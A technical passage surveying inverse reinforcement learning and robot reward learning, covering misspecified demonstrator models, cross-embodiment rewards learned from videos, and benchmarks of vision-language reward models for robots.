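If the demonstrator's noise has the assumed form, misjudging its level does no harm, because a wrong $\beta$ only multiplies the learned reward by a positive number, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Assuming the wrong form is more dangerous. Skalse and Abate prove that, for the standard noisy models, an arbitrarily small change in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred ranking. This happens because a demonstrator with very weak preferences acts almost the same as one with the opposite preferences. Ruling out small rewards doesn't help, since a reward can combine a large shaping term with a tiny real preference.

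### What the demonstrator knew and planned

What a demonstrator knows and how far ahead they plan are harder to measure than their speed. In a 2017 blog post, *Model Misspecification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Steinhardt and Evans warned that an algorithm can mistake these limits for preferences. In one of their examples, someone walks to a café that has already closed. An algorithm that assumes the person knew the opening hours infers that they wanted a walk and not a drink. In another, someone keeps forgetting their passwords, and the algorithm infers that they like resetting them.

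They also simulated a person called Alice who has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. A rational person would do it on the first day or never, because waiting only makes the result slightly less valuable. Alice waits until the last day. After she had waited six days, an algorithm that modeled her as rational apart from random noise calculated that she very likely didn't care about the task. When she finally did it, the algorithm attributed all her behavior to noise, and its estimate of how much she cared returned to roughly where it had started.

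A second algorithm allowed for hyperbolic discounting, in which people give extra weight to immediate rewards. Someone who discounts this way may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. This algorithm never became confident that Alice didn't care.

Checking an algorithm's predictions may not reveal such mistakes. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does boring work for 99 days to achieve a goal on day 100. An algorithm that infers that the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. One that identifies the goal but gets some of the steps towards it wrong could easily score lower. A robot that could reach the goal in a day would behave very differently under the two inferred rewards.

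A person's irrationality can help an observer infer their preferences, if the observer models it correctly. In an example from *Human irrationality* (Chan et al., 2021), a person can go for either of two prizes but risks falling into a hole. A rational person walks away whatever the prizes are worth, so the observer learns nothing about which one they prefer. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger prize, which reveals their preference.

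### Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from ability

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a person's limits and goals cannot both be learned from the same recordings without further assumptions. They describe a person by a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is the reward and $p$ is a planner, meaning any rule that turns a reward into a policy. The planner includes all the person's skills and biases. The observer knows the policy $\pi$ perfectly and looks for a pair with $p(R) = \pi$.

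Any reward can be paired with a planner that produces $\pi$, because the planner could ignore the reward and always produce $\pi$. The behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward. Using an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann add that, whatever policy a robot then chooses, under some possible reward its loss is at least half the largest loss possible.

A natural reply is that scientists always face many explanations and choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Three absurd explanations turn out to be nearly as short as any:

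- The person wants nothing and follows $\pi$ regardless.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever $\pi$ prescribes and always takes the largest immediate reward.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for doing whatever $\pi$ prescribes and always takes the smallest immediate reward.

Any program that produces a correct pair can also produce $\pi$, by applying the planner to the reward. A few more lines of code then turn $\pi$ into one of the absurd pairs. So the program for a correct pair can't be much shorter than the programs for the absurd ones.

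More worryingly, the behaviour of a person trying to maximise $R$ with planner $p$ also fits someone who has the reward $-R$ and plans in exactly the opposite way. In the prize example, the demonstrator could be trying to do as badly as possible with prizes worth −6 and −10. The near prize is then worth −4.86 to the demonstrator and the far one −4.30, so it takes the near one, which has the lower value. This explanation is about as simple as the true one, and a capable robot that maximised the reversed reward would do the worst thing possible by the true reward.

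These results hold for any programming language in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign, are short to write. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is considerably longer than the absurd ones, because it would have to include a lot of detail about human biases, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The problem of the reversed reward doesn't depend on this conjecture.

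Watching the person in more environments doesn't solve the problem either, because someone who plans in reverse will do so in every environment. Cao and colleagues proved that demonstrators with different dynamics can determine a reward up to a constant, but this requires the observer to know how the demonstrators plan.

People nevertheless infer each other's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about what others probably want and what counts as a mistake. Their theorem rules out learning goals from behaviour without such assumptions, but fairly weak ones might be enough. For example, we can exclude the reversed reward by assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want.

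### Learning biases from tasks with known rewards

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested two sets of assumptions. Both assume that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar tasks. The first also assumes that the observer already knows the reward in a set of tasks, while the second assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

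In the first version, a neural network learns to predict the demonstrator's actions, including mistakes, from a map and its known rewards. The algorithm then freezes the network and adjusts its estimates of the unknown rewards on other maps until the predicted actions match the recorded ones. In the second version, the network first learns to imitate a simulated optimal agent. The algorithm then adjusts the network and the reward estimates together to fit the real demonstrator's actions.

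Shah and colleagues used 12 simulated demonstrators on grids with seven rewarded squares. Some planned only a few steps ahead, some gave in to small rewards on the way to larger ones, and some misjudged the risk of slipping. Half of them also acted noisily. The table shows the percentage of the maximum true reward that an optimal planner obtained using the learned reward. This measures how well the learned reward works when a more capable agent takes over from a biased demonstrator.

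| Method | All 12 demonstrators | Optimal | Overconfident | Overconfident and noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn biases, some rewards known | 89.5 | 86.9 | 82.1 | 79.2 |
| Learn biases, starting near optimal | 86.4 | 88.5 | 86.7 | 86.3 |
| Assume a noisy demonstrator | 79.7 | 73.9 | 70.7 | 84.1 |
| Assume an optimal demonstrator | 67.0 | 87.3 | 87.5 | 7.0 |
| Exact planner instead of a network | 71.9 | 98.1 | 97.5 | 8.7 |

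On average, learning the demonstrator's biases scored about 7 to 10 percentage points higher than assuming noise and about 19 to 22 higher than assuming optimality. But the network only approximates planning, which lowered its scores. With an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner scored 98.1%, against about 87% for the learned planners. The exact planner did almost as well with an overconfident demonstrator, although it made no allowance for overconfidence. A demonstrator that eventually reaches the best square reveals where that square is, and on these maps an optimal planner needs to know little else. The exact planner failed badly when the demonstrator was noisy, so its advantage is limited to demonstrators that make few random mistakes.

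Shah and colleagues also tested the second version without the near-optimal start. Its average score fell from 86.4% to 2.6%, as one would expect from the reversed-reward problem. Yet for the optimal demonstrator, the version without this start predicted actions on new maps more accurately, at 72.4% against 63.6%. It predicted better even though the reward it learned was nearly useless, which supports Steinhardt and Evans's warning.

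All of these demonstrators were simulated. The assumption that people plan the same way in similar tasks is strong, since they may use different rules of thumb for different tasks.

### Estimating what the demonstrator believed

A more specific approach assumes that the demonstrator plans well but may be wrong about what its actions do. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016) look for the combination of reward, demonstrator's beliefs about the dynamics, and real dynamics that makes the recordings most probable. The demonstrator's choices can then provide information about places it avoids. For example, if an expert takes long detours around a forest, the forest is probably hard to cross.

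They tested the method with a simulated traveller on satellite maps, where a move succeeded 80% of the time on open ground and 30% in forest. The method needed far fewer demonstrations than two earlier methods to predict the expert's behaviour well, and it also did better on a second map. However, they assumed that the expert's beliefs were correct, so the gain came from learning the real dynamics more accurately. The test doesn't show whether the method can detect a mistaken belief.

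Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, allow the person's beliefs about the dynamics to be wrong, but they need to know the real dynamics and the rewards in a set of training tasks. They also assume that the person's beliefs don't change. Their algorithm searches for the dynamics under which the person's actions in the training tasks would have made sense, then uses those dynamics to infer the reward in a new task.

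One training task may not be enough. If someone is always trying to reach the same square, the algorithm can explain any action as the result of a belief that it leads there. Recording the person on several tasks with different goals rules this out.

In one simulation, a user moved around a grid with wrong beliefs about what each button did, much like an agent that expects body 1 but has body 2. Standard IRL failed to learn the user's reward. IRL learned it accurately when Reddy and colleagues first estimated the user's beliefs from known tasks. They also tried a variant of Herman and colleagues' method that learned the beliefs and the reward together, which did better than chance but much worse than estimating the beliefs first.

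Reddy and colleagues then studied 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft. The players' actions made more sense for a slower version of the game than the one they were playing. The researchers used this estimate of how players thought the game worked to build an assistant. It worked out where the player expected each action to take the craft, then chose the action that would actually take it there. With this help, players succeeded significantly more often and crashed significantly less. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

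This is good evidence that people act on a wrong model of the dynamics and that software can estimate that model. But Reddy and colleagues didn't infer the players' rewards, so the evidence that this approach improves learned rewards comes only from simulation. The estimated dynamics also had at most seven adjustable numbers in the tasks with continuous states, and the researchers expect richer models to need stronger assumptions.

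### Allowing for unknown dynamics

Sometimes the observer can't estimate the demonstrator's dynamics at all. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that learns a reward using its own dynamics, as the second observer did in the prize example. The robot looks for a reward that depends only on the state and would lead it to visit each state as often as the expert did. It may be unable to match those visits if its body can't reproduce the expert's movements, and the paper gives a rank condition for when it can.

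When it is possible, they prove a limit on how much the robot loses compared with learning from an expert that has the robot's own dynamics:

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{\gamma\, R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; d(T^L, T^E)$$

$R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute value of the true reward. For each action in each state, the absolute differences between the robot's and the expert's outcome probabilities add up to a total, and $d$ is the largest of these totals. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 10. The bound already reaches 10 when the probability of one outcome differs by 5.6 percentage points, so it is informative only for very similar bodies.

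This limit applies to the robot's behaviour, not to the accuracy of the learned reward, so it doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem. A robot that learns the wrong reward can still visit the right states if it uses that reward with the same dynamics it assumed during learning. If the reward were then used in a third body, its errors could lead that body to the wrong states.

Viano and colleagues also propose a more robust method, which treats the expert's dynamics as a disturbed version of the robot's and trains a policy to cope with the worst disturbance up to a chosen size. In tests on small discrete problems and continuous ones, its performance was more stable than standard IRL's when the dynamics differed. Users still have to choose the maximum disturbance without knowing the expert's dynamics, and a policy trained for a large one may be needlessly cautious.

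The goal of the robust method is also to visit the same states as the expert. This makes sense when the expert's choices would suit the robot too, but not when the expert's limits determined those choices. In the prize example, the fast robot would still take the near prize.

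## Rewards learned from videos of humans and other robots

A human hand and a robot's gripper share no motor commands, so methods that compare agents action by action don't work for them. But a camera can film both, and any robot with a camera can use a reward model that scores how the scene looks and ignores the commands that produced it. Such a model is a state-only reward with images as states, and like other state-only rewards, it can still be specific to one body.

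Different bodies also need different strategies and amounts of time. In *XIRL*, Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021) give the example of putting five pens into a cup. A hand can scoop up all five at once, while a two-fingered gripper may have to carry them one by one. When they filmed people moving five pens into one cup and then another, a bare hand took about 11 seconds and a pair of clamps about 38. A useful reward therefore can't just compare the robot with the person second by second.

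### How XIRL measures progress

XIRL (cross-embodiment inverse reinforcement learning) starts with videos of several bodies completing the same task. Nobody has to label the actions or mark which frames match. A neural network called an encoder turns each frame into an embedding, a list of 32 numbers. Two frames should get similar embeddings if the task is equally far along in both, whichever body is doing it.

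Zakka and colleagues trained the encoder with temporal cycle-consistency, a 2019 method for aligning videos. The algorithm picks a frame from one video, finds the most similar frame in a second video, and then finds the frame in the first video that is most similar to that one. If the embeddings track progress well, this last frame is the one the algorithm originally picked.

Training requires a smooth version of "most similar", so the algorithm uses weighted averages. Let $u_1, u_2, \dots$ be the embeddings of the first video's frames and $v_1, v_2, \dots$ those of the second. Starting from frame $t$ of the first video, the outward step gives

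$$\tilde v = \sum_k \alpha_k v_k, \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{e^{-\|u_t - v_k\|^2}}{\sum_l e^{-\|u_t - v_l\|^2}}$$

The return step gives each frame $k$ of the first video a probability, and the loss is the squared distance between the average position and the starting point:

$$\beta_k = \frac{e^{-\|\tilde v - u_k\|^2}}{\sum_l e^{-\|\tilde v - u_l\|^2}}, \qquad \text{loss} = \Big(\sum_k k\,\beta_k - t\Big)^2$$

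For example, suppose each embedding is a single number. A fast body's video has three frames with embeddings 0, 2 and 4, and a slow body's has five frames with embeddings 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. A round trip from the fast video's first frame ends at position 1.06 on average, for a loss of about 0.003. If the encoder gave every frame the same embedding, the trip would end at position 2 on average and the loss would be 1.

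The loss also discourages the encoder from recording the body's shape. The encoder can tell a video's frames apart by the number of blocks in the goal zone, which rises during every successful video, but not by the length of a stick, which is the same in every frame.

After training, the algorithm averages the embeddings of all the videos' last frames to get a goal embedding $g$. The reward for a state $s$, with embedding $\phi(s)$, is

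$$r(s) = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\,\|\phi(s) - g\|^2$$

where $\kappa$ is the average distance between the first frames and the goal, which keeps the reward in a manageable range. The encoder then stays fixed while a new body learns by trial and error. This reward doesn't refer to time or to any particular demonstration, so fast and slow bodies can both use it.

### Four bodies and three blocks

Zakka and colleagues tested XIRL on X-MAGICAL, a benchmark they built. It is a two-dimensional simulation in which an agent pushes three blocks into a goal zone. The agent can be a long, medium or short stick, or a gripper with two arms that open and close. The long stick can sweep in all the blocks at once, while the short stick and the gripper often have to move them one at a time. Each body had 1,000 demonstrations, all successful, from policies trained on the true reward. The demonstrations averaged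 48 time steps for the long stick, 60 for the medium one, 82 for the short one and 111 for the gripper.

In the first test, the reward came from videos of the same body that would use it. Agents learned faster with XIRL than with rewards based on four other methods:

- features from a network trained to classify photographs
- a classifier that recognises final frames
- LIFS, which matches frames across bodies by elapsed time
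- TCN, which gives frames similar embeddings if they are close together in one video

In the second test, the encoder was trained on videos of three of the bodies, and the fourth learned from the resulting reward. XIRL again did clearly better than the learned alternatives. Agents also learned at least as fast with it as with the true reward. The true reward is the fraction of blocks in the zone, so it gives no credit for approaching a block. In these tests the policies received the exact positions of the agent and the blocks, and only the reward depended on images.

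The results were published as learning curves. The clearest numbers come from a harder test in *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos* (Kumar, Zamora and colleagues, 2022), which learned a reward from three of the four bodies, then trained the remaining one in a version of the task with randomised visual appearance. With XIRL's reward, the gripper succeeded 35% of the time and the long stick 56%. With the reward from the paper's own method, GraphIRL, they succeeded 58% and 99% of the time. GraphIRL also uses temporal cycle-consistency, but it first replaces each image with boxes around the objects and the distances between them, so colours and textures can't affect the reward.

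### From human videos to a robot arm

Zakka and colleagues also learned a reward from real videos of people pushing an object and used it to train a robot arm to push a puck, though only in simulation. The arm learned faster with this reward than with one given only for success or one from an earlier method that needed people to label matching frames.

Kumar and colleagues collected videos of people doing three tasks with varied objects and backgrounds, then trained an arm in simulation using only rewards learned from those videos. They ran each policy 15 times per task on the real arm. The table gives the success rates.

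| Task | XIRL | GraphIRL | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target, simulated | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| Push a cube, simulated | 19% | 83% | 51% |
| Reach a target, real | 26% | 86% | 93% |
| Push a cube, real | 27% | 60% | 47% |
| Put a peg in a box, real | 6% | 53% | 60% |

XIRL's reward was low even for successful robot episodes, probably because the robot's surroundings looked so different from those in the human videos. So a reward that works across bodies in a plain setting can fail when the surroundings change. GraphIRL's advantage over the hand-written reward for pushing is convincing only in simulation, because on the real arm GraphIRL had nine successes and the hand-written reward had seven.

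### Demonstrations of mixed quality

XIRL assumes that every video ends in success. Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024), in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, tested what happens when some videos don't. They added random actions to expert policies to produce videos in which the agent delivered anywhere from none to all of the blocks. They trained reward models on 200 videos from each of three bodies, then used the models to train the medium stick.

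XIRL failed on these videos, and the agent couldn't get a single block close to the zone. The encoder caused the failure, because temporal cycle-consistency matches the end of a failed video with the end of a successful one. The reward therefore rose towards the end of failures too. The goal embedding was not the cause, since it was computed from images of real successes.

Mattson and colleagues tried to fix this with several kinds of feedback. X-RLHF uses the Bradley–Terry model to learn a reward directly from 5,000 comparisons between videos, including comparisons between videos of different bodies. XIRL-Buckets sorts the videos into 18 groups by quality and applies temporal cycle-consistency only within each group. A third method learns embeddings from rankings of three videos. The accuracy in the table is how often each reward model picked the better of two medium-stick videos.

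| Method | Accuracy | How well the medium stick learned |
|---|---|---|
| XIRL, successful videos only | 84% | Consistently delivered all three blocks |
| X-RLHF | 85% | Much better than XIRL on mixed videos, but below XIRL on successful ones |
| XIRL-Buckets | 71% | Slightly worse than X-RLHF |
| Classifier of final frames | 76% | Poorly |
| XIRL, mixed videos | 75% | Delivered nothing |
| Rankings of three videos | 67% | Poorly |

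How accurately a reward model ranked recordings was a poor predictor of how useful it was for training agents. XIRL on mixed videos ranked recordings more accurately than XIRL-Buckets but was useless for training. One likely reason is that an agent in training encounters situations that are rare in the recordings, and incorrect rewards in a few critical situations can stop it from learning. The change of body mattered less here, because X-RLHF ranked videos of the medium stick as accurately as videos of the bodies it had trained on. This was a fairly easy test, since the medium stick's length is between those of two training bodies.

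The agents trained with X-RLHF learned to push as many blocks as possible into the zone at once, but the reward gave them little incentive to continue after two blocks. An agent has to move away from the zone to fetch another block, and X-RLHF's reward stayed flat during that trip. XIRL's reward, when learned from successful videos, kept rising.

All the feedback in this study came from a program with access to the true reward. The repairs might work less well with feedback from people, who make mistakes.

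### Learning what the user cares about

People often care about how a robot does a task as well as whether it finishes. In *What Matters to You?*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023) changed the X-MAGICAL task so that the user wanted the blocks either kept out of a forbidden zone or pushed together instead of one at a time. A reward trained with temporal cycle-consistency gave high scores to videos that made progress while breaking these rules. This happens because the encoder is trained to tell frames apart. If the blocks stay out of the forbidden zone in every frame of every good video, that fact doesn't help to distinguish the frames, so training doesn't lead the encoder to record it.

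Their method, RAPL, adjusts the encoder using a user's rankings of three videos. If the user ranks videos 1, 2 and 3 from best to worst, training makes video 1 more similar to video 2 than to video 3. It maximises

$$P = \frac{e^{-d(1,2)}}{e^{-d(1,2)} + e^{-d(1,3)}}$$

where $d$ is the optimal transport distance. This is the least total movement needed to turn one video's set of embeddings into the other's. The robot then gets more reward the more closely its own embeddings match those of a preferred demonstration. The distance ignores the order of the frames, so a video played backwards counts as a perfect match. This would be a problem for a task such as opening a drawer, where closing it produces the same images in reverse.

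Tian and colleagues used 150 rankings from a simulated user. A Franka robot arm trained with RAPL's reward succeeded at pushing objects together about 70% of the time, similar to its success rate with the true reward. With the other learned rewards, it never succeeded much more than 10% of the time. They then used the rewards learned from Franka videos to train a different robot arm, the Kuka. RAPL again performed about as well as the true reward, even though the correlation between the two fell from 0.59 on the Franka to 0.47 on the Kuka. The arm hardly ever succeeded with the other learned rewards.

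In another test, a reward learned from the short stick helped the medium stick do better than the short stick. The short stick has trouble keeping the blocks together and succeeded about 60% of the time, while the medium stick succeeded about 80% of the time with the same reward model. People hope a learned reward will allow this kind of improvement, since a copied policy would have kept the short stick's limits.

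The evidence is promising but limited. Two arms that push objects across a table can use much the same strategy, so switching between them was an easier change than switching from a hand to a gripper. Mattson and colleagues' ranking method, which was based on RAPL, did poorly, possibly because the videos were mixed or because it used a simpler distance measure.

### Learning from everyday videos

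Videos recorded for a specific robot task are expensive, so two groups used a public collection of about 220,000 short clips of people handling household objects. In *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*, Chen, Nair and Finn (2021) trained a classifier, DVD, to judge whether two videos show the same task. The robot predicts a video for each of many possible action sequences and picks the sequence whose video DVD rates as the best match to a human demonstration.

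DVD was tested on a real arm in a toy kitchen it had not seen before, after training on robot videos of two tasks and human videos of up to twelve. With six human tasks, the arm closed a door in 13 of 20 trials and moved a tissue box in 14 of 20. With robot videos alone, it closed the door 5 times and moved the box at most 8 times, while random actions succeeded 5 times at each. More variety didn't reliably help, as training with nine or twelve human tasks gave only 9 to 11 successes per task. An earlier classifier trained only on human videos closed the door 4 times, so a little robot footage probably matters. The tasks also required little precision, since closing a door is much less exacting than inserting a plug.

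In *Learning Reward Functions for Robotic Manipulation by Observing Humans*, Alakuijala, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues (2022) learned rewards from videos of people, without any robot videos. Their method, HOLD, has two versions. One estimates how long a person would take to get from the current image to an image of the finished task, and the other measures the distance between embeddings of the two images. In both, the reward is higher the closer the scene seems to the goal. Simulated arms learned much faster when HOLD was combined with a reward for success. With the success reward alone, an arm needed about 10 times as much practice to learn to push a puck and over 18 times as much to learn to open a drawer.

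The models' scores on human videos didn't predict which of them would train robots well. Accuracy on recordings was also misleading in the study by Mattson and colleagues.

### Following the hand instead of the object

Without the extra reward for success, HOLD failed at pushing the puck. The arm quickly learned to move to its position in the goal image, but not to move the puck. In most human videos, the hand's position is a good clue to how much time is left, so a model can predict this well with little information about the object. The resulting reward wrongly depends on the position of the arm more than on the puck.

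RAPL's rankings moved the encoder's attention from the gripper to the objects and the goal region. A more direct solution is to leave the hand out of the reward. *Learning to Imitate Object Interactions from Internet Videos* (2022) did this by rewarding a simulated robot for reproducing an object's path. In *X-Sim*, Dan, Kedia and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to real robots. They track the position and rotation of each object in a human video, then train a robot in a simulated copy of the scene to move the objects through the same sequence of poses. Finally, they train a camera-based policy on the successful simulated runs.

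Across five tasks on a real Franka arm, X-Sim made about 30% more progress on average than the methods it was compared with, including two that copied the person's hand movements. Copying the hand's path worked well in kitchen tasks, where the person and robot moved in similar ways, but not in tabletop tasks, where the arm couldn't reproduce the person's movements.

Some recent work trains a policy on human and robot data together, without learning a reward. *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (2026) argues that such a policy needs separate weights for each body. A policy that responded only to the object's position would have to give a human hand and a gripper the same command. A reward model avoids this problem because it doesn't produce commands. But *BATCH* (2026) warns that models trained on both kinds of data can learn to tell the bodies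 apart and rely on cues specific to each, and a reward model could do the same.

### When the new body needs another strategy

A robot rewarded for moving an object along the path it took in a human video doesn't have to copy the person's hand movements, but it still has to copy their strategy. If the person scoops up five pens at once, a gripper that carries one pen at a time can't make all five move together. A looser reward would give the robot more freedom but make learning harder. *Crossing the Human-Robot Embodiment Gap* (2025) found that simulated robots learned fastest and performed best when the reward followed the object's full path instead of a few points along it.

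Estimated time to the goal seems to avoid this problem, because it doesn't prescribe a path. Alakuijala and colleagues point out that a robot half as fast as a person can still use the person's times, since doubling them all doesn't change which of two scenes is closer to the goal. However, the order can change if different things are difficult for the two bodies. Suppose the goal is to put all the pens in a cup. A human hand might need 2 seconds to scoop up five pens lying beside the cup and drop them in, and 3 seconds to fetch a single pen from across the table. A gripper that carries one pen at a time might need 10 seconds for the first job and 6 for the second. A reward learned from the hand would rate the scene with five pens as closer to the goal, although the gripper would take longer to finish it.

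The estimated time depends on the body because it is a value function, which reflects the demonstrator's abilities as well as its goal. Fu and colleagues had tried to separate the two, whereas HOLD uses the value as the reward. The finished task still scores highest, so a good planner would probably complete it, but a weaker one might just gather the pens into a pile.

XIRL reduces this problem by learning from several bodies at once, so its encoder is trained on examples of blocks arriving both together and one by one. The nine ways of moving pens would have been a stronger test, but Zakka and colleagues trained the encoder on all nine and didn't use the reward to train a robot. They did show that the learned reward gave sensible scores to successes and failures on this task.

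### When the new body cannot reach the goal

Suppose the videos show people putting a book on a high shelf, and the robot's arm is too short to reach it. The robot may get closest to the goal image by holding the book up below the shelf forever. Its owner would probably prefer it to leave the book on the table, but a reward based on similarity to the goal can't reflect this preference unless the training data include failures and how people judged them.

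In *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics*, Cao, Hao and colleagues (2021) estimate the probability that the new body could follow each demonstration and give less weight to those it probably couldn't. This helps if some people in the videos used a lower shelf. If every video ends at the high shelf, the robot needs a new goal, which reweighting the videos can't provide.

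### Effort and force

Two robots can look identical on camera while lifting a glass, even if one grips it ten times as hard. A reward that depends only on the image is the same for both, even if one is wasting energy or about to break the glass. People's soft hands rarely break glasses, so the videos used to train a model may not include a broken one. The reward learned from the steady table robot had the same gap, with no penalty for broken plates.

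Tracking objects doesn't solve this problem. X-Sim uses default values for mass, friction and stiffness because it doesn't estimate them from the video, and it handles only rigid objects. A grip that works in simulation could therefore be too weak or too strong for the real object. Designers can add a penalty for force using the robot's own sensors, but they can't learn how large the penalty should be from ordinary videos of people, which contain no force measurements.

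## General-purpose reward models for robots

XIRL learns a separate reward for each task. In 2025 and 2026, several groups tried to build one model that could score any task on any robot. They started with a vision-language model, a neural network trained on a huge collection of images and text, and trained it further on videos of many robots and people. The resulting model takes a video and an instruction, such as "place the mug in the sink", and scores how far along the task is. Like XIRL's reward, the score depends on images and not on motor commands.

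The approach works only if progress looks much the same across different bodies. It also depends on the training labels, because large video datasets don't come with human-written progress scores for every frame.

### What the training labels assume

The easiest progress label to obtain is a frame's position in its video. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, sampled videos from 24 data sources: 20 sets of robot recordings, two of people handling objects and two of simulated robots. They took eleven frames from each video, at every 10% of its length from 0% to 100%, and used these percentages as the progress scores.

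Dividing by the length of the video removes differences in overall speed, so a robot that does everything at half speed gets the same labels as a fast one. But a new body usually slows down some parts of a task more than others. Suppose one arm takes 2 seconds to grasp a plug and 8 to insert it, while another takes 6 seconds to grasp it and 4 to insert it. The completed grasp is labelled 0.2 in the first arm's videos and 0.6 in the second's, although the task is equally far along. A model trained on both can predict the average of 0.4, or it can learn to recognise each arm and score it separately, but neither solution gives a reliable score for a third arm.

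Wu and colleagues' results suggest that these labels are hard to predict. Their model's average error fell from 0.378 to 0.302 after the extra training, but always answering 0.5 would give an error of 0.27 if the eleven labels are equally common in the test data. The model may be weak, or a frame may contain too little information to show what fraction of the recording has passed.

In their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) advise against assuming that progress runs at a fixed rate. Progress can jump when a robot finishes part of a task and plateau for a long time during waiting or careful alignment.

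The harm from a wrong rate depends on how designers use the score. If they reward success and add only the discounted change in the score, the score is a potential. Ng and colleagues' theorem then guarantees that a wrong rate can't change the best policy, though it may slow learning. Wu and colleagues instead use the score itself as the reward at each step. If success ends the episode, this can encourage a robot to stop just short of the goal. With a discount factor of 0.9, holding a score of 0.9 forever is worth 9, compared with 1 for finishing at once.

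Other training signals rely less on time:

| Training signal | How researchers produce it | What it assumes about speed and strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Time order | Give later frames of a successful video higher scores | Each stage takes the same share of the time on every body, and the robot never stalls or retreats |
| Rewound video | Play part of a successful video backwards and lower the score | Moving back along the path always undoes progress, even if a robot has to back away to improve its grip |
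| Shortened video | Cut a successful video off early and give partial credit | Very little if someone judges the last frame; the same as time order if the cutting point sets the score |
| Changed instruction | Keep the video but pair it with a task that the robot didn't do | Nothing about speed, and little about strategy |
| Comparison | Pair a success with a failure at the same task | Nothing about speed if both clips have the same number of frames; any successful strategy beats a failed one |

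Artificial failures can look unlike real ones. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey and benchmark, *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, that a video of an object being dropped looks quite different from a successful video played backwards. Videos paired with changed instructions teach a model to check which task the robot did, but they seldom show a robot attempting the right task and putting the object in the wrong place.

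### Accuracy on familiar robots

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) draws on two collections of robot data. Open X-Embodiment contains about a million demonstrations from many laboratories, on 22 types of robot. RoboArena contains trials of robot policies on a Franka arm, scored by human judges. Nearly all the Open X-Embodiment demonstrations are successes, so Lee and colleagues created failures by changing instructions and shortening videos. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counts as a partial success if the instruction is changed to putting the pepper on a shelf, and as a complete failure if it is changed to cleaning the pot.

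They scored each video from 1, for no progress, to 5, for a fully completed task. Other AI models wrote and checked the new instructions. Lee and colleagues then used about 45,000 examples to train the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model from Alibaba.

For their benchmark, RoboRewardBench, people checked 2,831 further examples from 14 types of robot. Lee and colleagues tested 22 models on it and measured the average distance between the predicted and correct scores. Always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2 if the five scores were equally common. The larger RoboReward model had the lowest error, 0.67, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini at 0.69. The full GPT-5 had an error of 0.81 and the smaller RoboReward model 0.85. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained specifically for robotics, came eleventh with 0.91. The ranking is probably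 out of date, because the models are from 2025 or earlier and Google has since released a successor to its robotics model.

The averages hide large differences between datasets. The table shows the errors for eight of the 23.

| Robot and task | RoboReward 8B | Qwen3-VL 8B, before robot training | GPT-5 mini | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xArm, picking and placing | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
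| UR5, four tabletop tasks | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Franka, pushing and turning objects | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 1.21 |
| PR2, handling objects on a table | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| WidowX, household tasks | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| xArm, kitchen tasks | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.33 |
| Franka, setting a table and making coffee | 1.20 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Two xArms, unfolding a towel | 1.39 | 1.09 | 1.59 | 2.07 |

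The robot's body explains only part of the variation in error. RoboReward's error ranges from 0.40 to 1.20 on Franka arms and from 0.10 to 0.95 on single xArms, so the task and camera position must matter a lot too. Training on robot data also made the model less accurate in the last three rows. Each row is based on only 53 to 100 videos, so the smallest differences may be due to chance, but the drop in accuracy on the coffee and table-setting tasks is large.

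RoboRewardBench doesn't test transfer to a new body, because every robot in it also appears in RoboReward's training data and only the task descriptions are new.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar robots

*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL on over a million recordings of 21 types of robot, along with videos of people. Their model, Robometer, predicts the progress at each frame, whether the task is complete, and which of two videos shows the better attempt. The progress labels are still based on elapsed time, but operators often keep recording after a task is finished, so the researchers watched ten videos from each source to estimate how far through a recording the task usually ends.

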